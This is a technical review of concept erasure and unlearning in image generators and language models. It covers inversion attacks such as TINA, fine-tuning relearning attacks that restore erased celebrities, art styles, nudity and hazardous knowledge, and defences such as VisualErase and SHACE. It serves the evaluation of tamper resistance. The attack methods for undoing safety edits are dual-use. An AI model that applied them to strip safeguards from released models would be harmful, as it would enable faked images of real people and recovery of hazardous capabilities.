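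TINA, short for text-free inversion attack, does it with an empty prompt throughout. Let $z_t$ be the compressed picture after $t$ steps towards pure noise. Neighbouring steps satisfy

$$z_t = a_t\, z_{t-1} + b_t\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed numbers from the noise schedule and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. Running backwards means computing $z_t$ from $z_{t-1}$, but $z_t$ appears on both sides. The usual shortcut is to feed the network the previous picture instead, which introduces a small error at each step. With no prompt to guide the network, these errors build up until the result no longer shows the target properly. TINA corrects each $z_t$ by gradient descent until the two sides nearly agree, with 25 rounds of correction at each of 50 steps.

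The defences appeared to fail badly against TINA. When STEREO was used to erase the tench, a fish, textual inversion succeeded 2% of the time and TINA 72%. Against Scissorhands, another erasure method, the rates were 0% and 78%. Xiang and colleagues concluded that this "proves that current methods merely obscure concepts".

A few months later, the same group found that TINA's success rates alone could not show that the edited models retained Van Gogh's style. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the original attack on an untrained denoising network with random weights. TINA still "recovered" Van Gogh's style 60% of the time and Taylor Swift's face 88% of the time. Its rates for Van Gogh on the trained, edited models had been 44% to 80%.

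The number of values each attack can adjust suggests how this can happen. For a standard 512-pixel image, the starting noise in Stable Diffusion contains 16,384 numbers, exactly as many as the compressed picture. TINA sets all of them separately for every picture, so the noise could carry the picture itself, with the network doing little more than passing it through. A learned word has only 768 numbers, and it must work for every picture and from noise that the attacker did not choose.

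TINA+ tries to block this route by checking whether the path from picture to noise looks like real diffusion. If one adds random noise to a compressed picture $z_0$ with $D$ numbers, the sum of their squares should on average be

$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t \|z_0\|_2^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as noise replaces the picture. On the random network the sum collapsed far below this value. TINA+ penalises such a collapse, and replaces the first tenth of the backward path with ordinary added noise. Its success rate on the random network was 0% for both Van Gogh and Taylor Swift.

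Much of the original finding holds after this correction. TINA+ recovered the tench from STEREO 66% of the time and Van Gogh's style 46% of the time. But a random network is a fairly easy control to pass because it can't generate recognizable images. A harder test would use a competent model trained without any tench, which might still reconstruct one from what it learned about other fish.

TINA+ is also much more useful as a test than as an attack, because each image it produces is a copy of a picture of the target that the user must supply. An attacker who wants new images would do better with a learned word.

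### A defence that survives all of these

In October 2026, the group behind TINA published a defence against it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, start from pairs of pictures. To erase Van Gogh, they take a picture in his style and use image-editing software to make realistic versions with the same layout. They then train the network to turn a noisy version of the painting into the realistic picture. If $z_t$ is the noisy painting, $z^{\text{ref}}$ the compressed realistic picture, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture, the network learns to predict

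$$\frac{z_t - \alpha_t\, z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

The network learns to predict the noise that would be present if the noisy input had been made from the realistic picture, both with the original prompt and with an empty one. A further loss term keeps its predictions on the realistic pictures close to the original model's.

The empty prompt matters most. When Xiang and colleagues trained only with the original prompt, TINA+ still recovered the style 66% of the time. Training only with the empty prompt reduced this to 2%, and using both reduced it to 0%. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against this defence and earlier ones on Van Gogh's style.

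| Model | Prompt search (UnlearnDiffAtk) | Textual inversion | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96 | 60 | 76 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 32 | 8 | 60 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2 | 44 | 68 |
| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 46 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores in the textual inversion column probably understate how well the attack works. In the earlier TINA experiments, the word learned for Van Gogh's style mostly produced portraits of Van Gogh himself, which a style classifier may well mark as failures. This would help explain why textual inversion scores only 8% against Erased Stable Diffusion, even though the human raters in 2023 saw the style come back clearly.

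VisualErase did nearly as well on Taylor Swift's face and on nudity, with little loss in general image quality. These results are impressive, but they cover one artist, one celebrity and one type of content, against seven existing attacks that weren't designed for VisualErase. The method also redirects paintings towards realistic pictures, and it's unclear how far this removes the model's ability to paint like Van Gogh rather than masking it with a stronger tendency towards realism. None of the seven attacks changes the weights, so these tests can't distinguish removal from masking.

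### What the rule buys

When the weights are fixed, the attacker can change only the input, so one can measure how much information the attacker added and ask whether it could have specified the target by itself. If a single word makes the model generate many new French horns from random noise, that is good evidence that the edited weights still hold most of what is needed to draw one. Recovering a single picture from noise tailored to it is poor evidence unless a control shows that the same method fails on a network without the knowledge.

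Changing the weights gives up this advantage. Even the small one-layer LoRA correction described earlier has 65,536 adjustable numbers, about 85 times as many as a learned word. The attacker would usually train many such corrections on pictures of the target.

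## Why retraining on examples is the baseline attack

Evaluators should first run fine-tuning on clean examples of the target, as the baseline attack, because it requires very little of the attacker and is likely to work.

### What the attack requires

An attacker who wants to restore Stable Diffusion's ability to generate French horns can fine-tune it on captioned photographs of French horns, using the same loss that originally trained it. A language model can likewise be retrained with its original next-word loss. The attacker doesn't need to invent a new objective, whereas defeating Safe Latent Diffusion without changing the weights took a purpose-built attack.

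The attacker doesn't need to understand the edit, because each fine-tuning update moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on an example. This is true whether the developer steered noise predictions away from the target or scrambled a layer's activations. Other methods are less general. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes models on which further training restored the forgotten knowledge, while every recovery method that changed the weights little or not at all failed.

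The edited model is also a good starting point for retraining. Its developer wanted it to keep drawing trumpets, polished brass and musicians' hands, and those abilities help an attacker teach it to draw a French horn. In theory, the number of updates needed to learn a task grows with the distance between the starting weights and weights that solve the task. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for particular tasks, and that methods designed to increase the distance have proved ineffective.

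A small experiment in Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, suggests how large this head start can be. BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, needed about 75 updates to reach the required level on a task it had never trained on, while a copy with random weights had not reached it after 1,000.

Finally, the attack needs far less computing and text than the original training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and then attacked them. Training one model took about 15,600 GPU-hours and 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The attack took about 17 hours on two slightly newer GPUs and used 305 million tokens, or roughly 1/460 of the GPU time and 1/1,800 of the text. Even this was an unusually long attack, with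 10,000 updates, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and its main concern is highly motivated malicious actors. A threat model for a released edit has to include those actors, and fine-tuning is a routine skill among them. But fine-tuning isn't always their easiest option. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) got past defences built to resist fine-tuning, and did so without computing any gradients. Resisting fine-tuning is therefore necessary for a claim of tamper resistance, but not sufficient.

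### Two senses of "trivial"

Pham and colleagues called fine-tuning "trivial". This can mean that the attack is easy and will probably succeed, or that its success proves very little, because the examples may have retaught the model the concept.

Retraining on examples is an easy attack, so a developer deciding whether to release a model should test it first. It doesn't matter to the victim of a faked photograph whether the model retained their face or relearned it. But because the model may have relearned it, a successful attack proves little about what an edit left behind. A researcher studying that question has good reason to use a different method, or at least to add a control.

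*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) shows why the control matters. Its controls are ten classifiers, each trained from scratch without a different class, and all scored 0% on the class they had not seen. An existing relearning attack then raised their accuracy on that class to between 39% and 86%, with an average of 70%. The controls had no knowledge of the class to recover, so a similar jump in an edited model would not show that the edit had left any behind.

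Even very fast recovery doesn't prove that an edit left the knowledge in the model. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model to suppress a memorised secret, then trained it on the secret itself. The secret came back after one to three updates, depending on which part of the model had been edited. The paper concludes that a secret that returns in one step "was not removed". The step count alone can't support this, because the training could have taught the secret again, and the unedited model needed two updates to reach the same level. The paper has better evidence from a probe of the edited model's internal activity, which still gave a perfect score.

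One partial remedy is to train on some of the forgotten facts and test on others. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) credits this design to Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, who found that the training restored facts the attacker had never supplied. If the facts are independent, the training examples can't have given away the test answers. The design still doesn't show how well a model that had never known the facts would do, and Deeb and Roger name the lack of a reliable reference model as an open problem.

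### Three kinds of training data

Some papers on "relearning" use clean examples of the target as training data, some use related material, and some use unrelated text or pictures. The table gives examples for an image generator that no longer draws French horns and a language model that no longer gives the name of an invented author.

| Training data | Image generator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
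| Clean examples of the target | Captioned photographs of French horns | The question about the author's name, with the answer |
| Related data | Trumpets, or an orchestra with no horns | Other facts about the author, or the names of other authors |
| Unrelated benign data | Landscapes | Encyclopaedia articles on other subjects |

The baseline uses clean examples because a real attacker would use them if they were available, and because they generally work best. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared training on forget data, on retain data and on a mixture of both. The mixture recovered the most from every unlearning method. Some models looked robust when the attacker had only retain data, but adding forget data recovered most of the forgotten content.

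Benign fine-tuning tests whether an edit survives ordinary use. A company that adapts a downloaded model to its own documents might undo the edit without meaning to, and an attacker with no examples might do the same thing deliberately. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's activations on the target much as RMU does, and found that it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text. By contrast, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed by a method called JensUn++ did not return after training on benign data. Surviving benign fine-tuning is useful, but it doesn't show whether an edit would withstand an attacker with clean examples.

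Related data is harder to define because data can be related to the target in more than one way. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, used a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made a model forget ten of the authors, then tried to recover those authors' full names by training it on one of two kinds of data. The first was other questions about the same ten people, such as where they were born. The second was questions about the full names of different authors, which had the same form as the target questions but contained none of the target answers.

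Training on examples that shared the form of the forgotten answers worked much better than training on examples that shared their subject. In one comparison, training on other authors' names recovered the forgotten names after a few updates. Training on other facts about the forgotten authors recovered no names, however long it continued, even though questions about those facts can contain the name itself.

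BLUR, an earlier benchmark, concluded that the topic of the retraining data mattered most. Yoon and colleagues found that BLUR trained for one full pass on sets of different sizes, so the larger sets got more updates. When they gave every set the same number of updates and took the best result reached during training, most of the advantage of on-topic data disappeared. In a test with Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text did about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

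Unrelated data doesn't always work, though. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few samples of forgotten or related material fully restored the knowledge, but irrelevant samples did not. A report that an edit "resists relearning" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the attacker's training data and number of updates.

### Recovery time

Earlier studies measured the speed of recovery in other units. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes "relearn time" as the number of epochs (full passes through the data) the edited model needs to regain its original accuracy on what it forgot, and warns that this measure can mislead. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) cites studies that counted seconds. Both units are hard to compare across studies, because a pass through 500 pictures contains more updates than a pass through 30, and seconds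 depend on the hardware.

Recovery time counts updates. Rosati and colleagues, in their paper on information content, define it as

$$\tau = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights after $t$ updates from the released weights $\theta_0$, $L$ is the average loss on the attacker's examples, and $\epsilon$ is the loss level that counts as recovery. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over any randomness in the attack. If the loss never falls to $\epsilon$, the recovery time is infinite.

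This number depends on both the model and the attack. An attack is defined by which weights it trains, how it turns gradients into updates, its learning rate and how it samples the examples. The learning rate alone can make a big difference. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues attacked a model edited with ELM, an unlearning method. Recovery took 120 updates at the lowest learning rate they tried and 20 at the highest.

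The paper on information content includes a model simple enough to work through by hand. It has a single weight, $\theta$, which is also its output whatever the input. Let the target be the answer $y = 1$, with the loss

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$$

The gradient is $\theta - y$. With a step size of 0.1, each update shrinks the gap between $\theta$ and 1 to 0.9 times its previous size. The loss is proportional to the square of the gap, so it shrinks to 0.81 times its previous size. If the target counts as recovered when the loss is at most 0.005, $\theta$ must reach 0.9.

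A model with no trace of the target starts at $\theta = 0$, where the loss is 0.5. After $n$ updates the loss is $0.5 \times 0.81^n$, so the attacker needs $0.81^n \le 0.01$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 100}{-\ln 0.81} = \frac{4.605}{0.2107} \approx 21.9$$

Updates come in whole numbers, so recovery takes 22. A model with half a trace starts at $\theta = 0.5$, where the loss is 0.125. The attacker now needs $0.81^n \le 0.04$:

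$$n \ge \frac{\ln 25}{-\ln 0.81} = \frac{3.219}{0.2107} \approx 15.3$$

That makes 16 updates. Leaving half the target in the model saves the attacker only six. Larger steps save far more. With a step size of 0.5, each update cuts the loss to a quarter of its previous value, and the two models need four updates and three. Recovery in four updates therefore doesn't show that a model kept a trace of the target.

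In the paper, the trace is left over from training. The model is trained once on the target, then on unrelated examples whose answer is zero, each of which pulls $\theta$ back towards zero. If the training step size is 0.5 and the target comes last, the trace is one half. One unrelated example after the target reduces it to a quarter, and recovery at the original attack step size of 0.1 then takes 20 updates.

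The toy model leaves out most of what makes real networks difficult. Its curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weight moves, is the same everywhere, so every update shrinks the loss by the same fraction. In a real network, an edit can change the curvature, and therefore the speed of the attack, without changing the starting loss. With only one weight, the toy model has no general features to help the attacker and no other skills for the attack to damage. It also has only one fact to learn, so we can't use it to test whether training on some facts brings back others.

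### The cost of starting again

An attacker with enough data and computing power can ignore the edited model and train another from scratch, however good the edit is. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, conclude that no change to a model's weights can make recovery impossible, and that the practical aim is to make it as resource-intensive as possible without ruining related useful skills. The same limit applies to image models. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) excludes from its tests an attacker who trains a replacement on the released model's outputs, because no defence in the weights could withstand that even in principle.

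This gives defenders a standard to aim for. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed making harmful fine-tuning so costly that the attacker "would rather start from scratch". They measure what a pretrained model is worth to the attacker by comparing it with a network that has random weights. When examples are scarce, they fix the number of examples and compare the best performance each network can reach. When examples are plentiful, they fix a level of performance $p$ and compare the computing cost $C$:

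$$C(\text{random weights},\,p) - C(\text{released weights},\,p)$$

A positive result means the released weights save the attacker work. An ideal defence would reduce both this saving and the gain in performance when examples are scarce to zero or below.

Some skills take so few examples to learn from scratch that removing them from a model can barely slow an attacker. Henderson and colleagues wanted to block a model from identifying a person's gender from a short professional biography, but a network with random weights could learn to do this with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. They had to replace all the pronouns in the biographies with "they" and "their" to make the experiment worthwhile.

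Large models are much more expensive to train. O'Brien and colleagues used a $476,000 computing contract for all their training runs, and those models were small and not especially capable. A company or a government could afford that, but few people would spend it to generate pictures of a single erased object, such as a French horn. Switching to someone else's model is a more realistic way around an edit, and Henderson and colleagues note that malicious actors can do this if an equally capable open model is available. An edit therefore can't raise an attacker's costs above the price of the cheapest alternative, which may be free.

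### Where the argument weakens

The case for the baseline is weakest when clean examples are hard to get. Someone trying to extract a stranger's phone number from a model doesn't have the number to train on. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) studies an attacker in roughly this position, who knows what kind of fact they want and what form the answer takes, but not the answer. The attacker therefore fine-tunes the model on question-and-answer pairs that the model generated. For private facts, this is a fairer test than training on the secret.

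Hazardous technical knowledge may be a similar case. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone able to run 100 updates could almost certainly run a few thousand more at little extra cost, so attackers may be limited by a lack of good data. The datasets and tests for the WMDP benchmark cost over $200,000 to make, and the benchmark is only a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Data containing the real thing might be harder to assemble.

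How much protection this gives depends on how many examples the attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into a dataset relates to the damage it can do. Early evidence from harmless skills isn't encouraging for defenders. Proud and Fram removed much of a model's ability to program in Perl, and retraining on eight examples restored at least half of what it had lost.

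The attack could also be slow if the model never had the skill. A few examples may be enough to bring back a skill that an edit suppressed, but a model that has to learn a whole subject needs many more. O'Brien and colleagues tested something close to this by filtering a subject out of the data before training. Their filtered models resisted 10,000 updates much better than edited ones did, although Rosati and colleagues later disputed how much of this resistance came from the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 updates a large number in absolute terms. Retraining is still the obvious attack to try, even when a skill takes longer to learn and so costs the attacker more.

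An edited model can be a worse starting point for learning the target than a model that has never seen it. In the BERT-Tiny experiment by Rosati and colleagues, a model that had learned the target and then had it removed needed about 252 updates to recover it, while a model that had never trained on the target needed about 75 to learn it. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the model that had never trained on the target also did worse on the skills the edit was meant to preserve.

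A defence might also let an attacker recover the target only by ruining the model's other abilities. An attacker who recovers French horns but can no longer get a recognisable picture of anything else has gained very little, so an attack should count as successful only if the model stays useful. If the edited model can't learn anything, its resistance to the attack is a sign of general damage, which also harms legitimate users. Proud and Fram checked for this by teaching invented facts to a model edited with PISCES, a method that targets particular internal features. The edited model learned five of eight facts, against six of eight for the unedited model, which rules out a total collapse in learning.

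Retraining can also fail because the evaluator did it badly. In one set of tests in *Distance Is Not Enough*, three of five optimiser settings recovered so little from any model that the researchers did not count them as attacks. Proud and Fram found a less obvious problem: when an attack makes very small updates to the weights, rounding can erase many of them. Their gentlest attack on the Perl model worked in the 32-bit format used for training, but 82% of the recovered performance disappeared when they tested the model in the 16-bit format usually used for release. Larger steps kept almost all of the recovery, so rounding is no real defence against an attacker who tries more than one setting.

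## How quickly fine-tuning restores erased concepts in image generators

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, an attacker with pictures of the erased concept can usually undo the erasure in 50 to 500 updates, which takes a few minutes on a consumer graphics card. Training on other subjects can also bring the concept back, but this depends much more on the erasure method.

### Training on the target

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, erased ten objects with Erased Stable Diffusion and with Unified Concept Editing, then tried to restore each one with two attacks that change the model's weights. The first was DreamBooth, a popular technique for teaching an image generator a particular subject, such as someone's dog. It fine-tunes the model on a few photographs of the subject captioned with a rare word. It also trains on generic pictures of the wider category, so that the model can still generate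 ordinary dogs. Liu and Zhang ran it on pictures of the erased object for 500 updates.

Their second attack turns the erasure loss around, as Tae and colleagues later did, and runs for about 200 updates. With $n_c$ and $n_0$ again standing for the predictions with and without the target's name, the edited model learns to output

$$n_a + \gamma\,(n_c - n_0)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength and $n_a$ is the prediction for a broader prompt, such as "a photo of a building" when the target is a church.

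A classifier recognised the requested object in 74.9% of the original model's images. Erased Stable Diffusion cut this to 0.5%, but DreamBooth raised it to 47.0% and the reversed loss raised it to 76.7%. Unified Concept Editing cut it to 11.2%, but DreamBooth raised it to 58.3% and the reversed loss raised it to 48.8%. When Liu and Zhang timed the attacks on one object, DreamBooth took about four minutes and the reversed loss about six.

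Against Unified Concept Editing, this is no better than Concept Inversion, which recovered 59.4% with the weights frozen. But Liu and Zhang weren't trying to find the strongest possible attack. Some of their runs failed, and a real attacker would try other settings. On the models edited with Unified Concept Editing, DreamBooth lowered the figure for golf balls from 68.5% to 15.0%, and the reversed loss recovered the tench only 4.5% of the time.

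Liu and Zhang conclude that the edits suppressed the objects without removing them, but these attacks can't establish that. The paper doesn't make clear whether the predictions in the reversed loss come from the edited model or the original. If they come from the original, the attack copies the object from a model that can still draw it. DreamBooth doesn't have this problem, but the edited model could have relearned the object from the photographs DreamBooth uses.

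*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) shows the speed more clearly for artists' styles. The paper introduces an erasure method called CeFlune. Five attacks that leave the weights frozen succeeded less often, on average, against CeFlune than against the eight other methods tested. To test fine-tuning, the paper trained a small LoRA correction on Van Gogh pictures for 100 updates, with one picture per update. A classifier found Van Gogh's style in 1% of CeFlune's images before fine-tuning, 93.5% after 50 updates, and 100% after 100 updates.

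After the attack, the Van Gogh style appeared in 81.5% to 98.5% of images from models edited with four other methods, including Erased Stable Diffusion and Unified Concept Editing. With Unified Concept Editing, the style was still present in 56.5% of images before the attack. The measure is also lenient, because a picture counts if the classifier ranks Van Gogh among its ten most likely artists.

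AdvUnlearn did much better, rising only from 8% to 27.5%. However, AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder, and the attack trained only the denoising network. An attacker who knew this could easily train the text encoder as well, or replace it with the public original.

### Training on other subjects

In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024; journal version 2026), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues tested how benign fine-tuning affects seven erasure methods. In one test they erased 100 celebrities, then trained for 1,000 updates on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. In another they erased cars, ships and birds, then trained on pictures of other things, such as trout, roses and lobsters. The table gives the percentage of images that showed the erased target before and after this training.

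| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects |
|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 |

The first five methods fine-tune the model to erase the target. Unified Concept Editing instead calculates new cross-attention weights from a formula, and MACE combines the two approaches. Some starting figures are high because the edit had hardly worked, as with SalUn on objects. EraseDiff, however, went from almost complete erasure to almost complete recovery.

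Erased concepts can also return quickly. In a smaller test with ten celebrities erased by MACE, the detector recognised them in 12% of images after 20 updates. With Erased Stable Diffusion, erasing more concepts at once made them come back more strongly, but the other six methods showed no such trend. Some images contained an erased object that the prompt had not mentioned, as when a request for an airplane produced a car, but this happened on fewer than 1% of prompts.

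The training pictures are portraits of other celebrities, which makes them related data, although Suriyakumar and colleagues call them unrelated. Their captions also have the same form as the test prompts, "A portrait of" followed by a name, and this kind of overlap mattered most in the language-model tests by Yoon and colleagues.

Another worry is that the training pictures might accidentally include the target. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) took more care to prevent this in *The Illusion of Unlearning*. For each target, they chose ten other concepts, which for golf balls ranged from golf clubs and tees to yoga mats and piano keyboards. A language model, instructed not to mention the target, wrote 50 prompts for each concept. Stable Diffusion 3 then made the pictures, using negative prompts to keep golf balls out of scenes where they would normally appear. A classifier checked the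 pictures so that the researchers could discard any that still contained the target.

*The Illusion of Unlearning* fine-tuned edited models on ten concepts, one after another, making eight passes through a set of 50 pictures for each. Its supplement reports that golf balls returned to Erased Stable Diffusion in 34% of test images after four concepts and 54% after all ten, up from 0% at the start. Van Gogh's style rose from 8% to 44% with Erased Stable Diffusion and from 15% to 70% with SalUn. Receler, which adds small trained modules to the network, held up much better, with golf balls reaching only 4% and Van Gogh's style 13%.

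The screening makes it unlikely that the model relearned golf balls from examples in the training images, though a classifier could miss a small ball on a distant fairway. The screened images can still be related to golf. If training began with the concepts closest to golf balls, as most descriptions of the procedure say, the model may have regained the ability to generate golf balls before it was trained on anything far from golf.

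Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used the same procedure on four edits. They report that golf balls returned to one version of Erased Stable Diffusion after fine-tuning on only 50 pictures, while neither golf balls nor Van Gogh's style returned to Receler.

The two studies got opposite results for Unified Concept Editing, even before fine-tuning. This method redirects the target's name to a replacement concept chosen by the developer, such as "outdoor activity" for golf balls. George and colleagues found golf balls in 1% of the edited model's images and Van Gogh's style in 31%. Aladawi and colleagues found golf balls in 80% and the style in 11%. They suspect that their settings and text format caused the failure with golf balls. Results may therefore depend as much on how the method is configured as on the method itself.

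### Fine-tuning on four photographs of a dog

*Erased but Recoverable* comes closer to what a typical user might do. It erased a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then used 200 updates to teach the model to draw a particular dog from four photographs. It did this with DreamBooth, with LoRA, and with Custom Diffusion, which trains a small part of the network to connect a new word to a subject.

The first number in each table cell is the percentage of ordinary prompts that produced the erased concept. The second is the success rate of the UnlearnDiffAtk prompt search.

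| Target and method | No fine-tuning | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guns** | | | | |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 2 / 20 | 24 / 51 | 6 / 60 | 10 / 46 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 8 / 36 | 10 / 48 | 10 / 42 | 14 / 56 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26 / 64 | 30 / 70 | 32 / 68 | 28 / 56 |
| SPM | 22 / 60 | 24 / 68 | 26 / 66 | 30 / 60 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 / 10 | 14 / 48 | 14 / 40 | 10 / 38 |
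| ResAlign | 4 / 36 | 8 / 56 | 4 / 36 | 8 / 34 |
| SHACE | 0 / 10 | 6 / 16 | 2 / 18 | 2 / 22 |
| **Van Gogh's style** | | | | |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 2 / 16 | 8 / 26 | 6 / 26 | 10 / 28 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 2 / 28 | 2 / 26 | 6 / 30 | 4 / 30 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 32 / 82 | 40 / 82 | 42 / 76 | 34 / 84 |
| SPM | 42 / 90 | 50 / 90 | 50 / 90 | 50 / 90 |
| Co-Erasing | 2 / 20 | 8 / 20 | 10 / 26 | 8 / 20 |
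| ResAlign | 8 / 16 | 10 / 18 | 8 / 22 | 8 / 20 |
| SHACE | 0 / 10 | 4 / 20 | 6 / 20 | 0 / 20 |

With ordinary prompts, most of these changes are small, far from the near-complete recoveries in *Unstable Unlearning*. The prompt search shows more damage. After LoRA training on the dog, it recovered guns from Erased Stable Diffusion 60% of the time, up from 20% before the training, while ordinary prompts did so only 6% of the time. An evaluator who fine-tuned the model and then tried only ordinary prompts would have missed most of this recovery.

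The last two methods in each half of the table are defences against this kind of training. ResAlign simulates the user's fine-tuning while it erases the concept. Its approximation, based on a mathematical tool called the Moreau envelope, treats the fine-tuned weights as

$$\theta' = \arg\min_w \; L_{\text{user}}(w) + \frac{1}{2\rho}\,\|w-\theta\|_2^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for the released weights, $L_{\text{user}}$ for the loss on the user's data, and $\rho$ for how far the weights may move. ResAlign then adjusts $\theta$ so that the concept stays suppressed at $\theta'$ as well, and repeats this for different kinds of fine-tuning.

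SHACE, the defence that *Erased but Recoverable* introduces, chooses where in the network to put the edit. Attention layers pass information between parts of the picture, and from the prompt to the picture. They do this through parallel units called heads, each with its own weights. SHACE looks for heads that hardly change when someone fine-tunes the original model. One part of its test compares the main directions of a head's output before and after fine-tuning:

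$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\|U_0^\top U\|_F^2}{r}$$

Here the columns of $U_0$ and $U$ are the $r$ main directions before and after, with $r = 8$, and the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $U_0^\top U$. The similarity is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if the spaces they span are orthogonal. For a head to count as stable, the size of its output must also stay steady. SHACE freezes the 30 most stable cross-attention heads during the erasure and uses much the same loss as Erased Stable Diffusion.

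The paper argues that fine-tuning tends to preserve these stable heads' original behaviour, so an edit stored in them won't last. Its evidence is that after an edited model is fine-tuned, their outputs are closer to the original model's than other heads' outputs are. But this would also happen if the edit had barely changed the stable heads.

The paper's own comparison of different choices of heads gives little support to the theory. These are its results for guns before and after DreamBooth.

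| Heads frozen during the edit | Ordinary prompts | Prompt search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 34 | 4 → 44 |
| 30 most stable | 0 → 6 | 10 → 16 |
| 30 at random | 2 → 4 | 34 → 42 |
| 30 least stable | 0 → 4 | 28 → 38 |

Freezing some heads clearly helps, but the choice of heads hardly matters on ordinary prompts. Choosing the stable heads works better against the prompt search, mainly because that edit was already stronger before DreamBooth. The scores are all multiples of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 test prompts, so some of these gaps may be differences of only one or two images.

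SHACE still works well as a defence against personalisation. It clearly beat ResAlign on guns, including with two fine-tuning methods that weren't used to choose the heads. After fine-tuning with those two methods, the prompt search had success rates of 20% and 18% against SHACE, and 48% in both cases against ResAlign. Tripling the DreamBooth updates to 600 made little difference to SHACE. The edited model also learned the new dog about as well as the unedited one, so its resistance wasn't simply a failure to learn. On Van Gogh's style, the two defences performed about equally after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning had weakened SHACE more.

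Both defences are designed for a user who isn't training the model to relearn the erased concept. The baseline attacker would replace the four photographs of a dog with photographs of guns, and these tests didn't include that attack on either defence. *Erased but Recoverable* acknowledges this gap and says that existing edits to the weights, including SHACE, offer no general guarantee against explicit relearning of the erased concept.

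### Why a concept might return under unrelated training

In the celebrity results, the model can't have relearned the target from the user's pictures, because portraits of Jimmy Carter and Amy Winehouse don't show what Andrew Garfield looks like. If his face comes back after training on them, the edited model must still have contained the information, and the training must have made it accessible again.

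Research on classifiers supports the same conclusion. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* found that many unlearning methods appear to work mainly because the model's internal features no longer line up with its final classification layer. A small change could realign them. Image generators have no such layer, so this support is only indirect.

The most common account of how the training does this uses gradients. Let $g$ be the gradient on the user's pictures and $L_c$ the loss on pictures of the target. After one small update with step size $\lambda$,

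$$L_c(\theta - \lambda g) \approx L_c(\theta) - \lambda\, g \cdot \nabla L_c(\theta)$$

If the product $g \cdot \nabla L_c(\theta)$ is positive, the update that improves the model on the user's pictures also makes it better at drawing the target. This is plausible for golf balls and other round, white objects, which probably share many weights. It would also be consistent with the damage that edits do to neighbouring concepts, since training that repairs those concepts may partly restore the target.

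A direct test would measure the product for different training pictures and check whether it predicts which concepts return. Aladawi and colleagues offer less direct evidence. They gave an edited model extra erasure training that avoided changing how it processes a chosen set of other concepts. Choosing things that look like golf balls, such as eggs and pearls, delayed the return of golf balls to the fourth checkpoint, while choosing other sports balls delayed it only to the second. This suggests that visual similarity matters more than category, but the experiment tests a defence rather than the gradients that cause the return.

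Suriyakumar and colleagues tried to prove a version of the gradient account for a very simple denoiser, which multiplies the noisy picture by a matrix to predict the noise. They conclude that some return is inevitable whenever the directions in which fine-tuning pushes the weights overlap with the erased ones. A case with one direction shows why this doesn't settle the matter. Let the noisy input be

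$$x = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ comes from the user's picture, $\epsilon$ is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\alpha$ sets the mixture. The model predicts the noise as $wx$, and the proof represents successful erasure by $w = 0$. The gradient of the average squared error is then

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}[x\epsilon] = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha}$$

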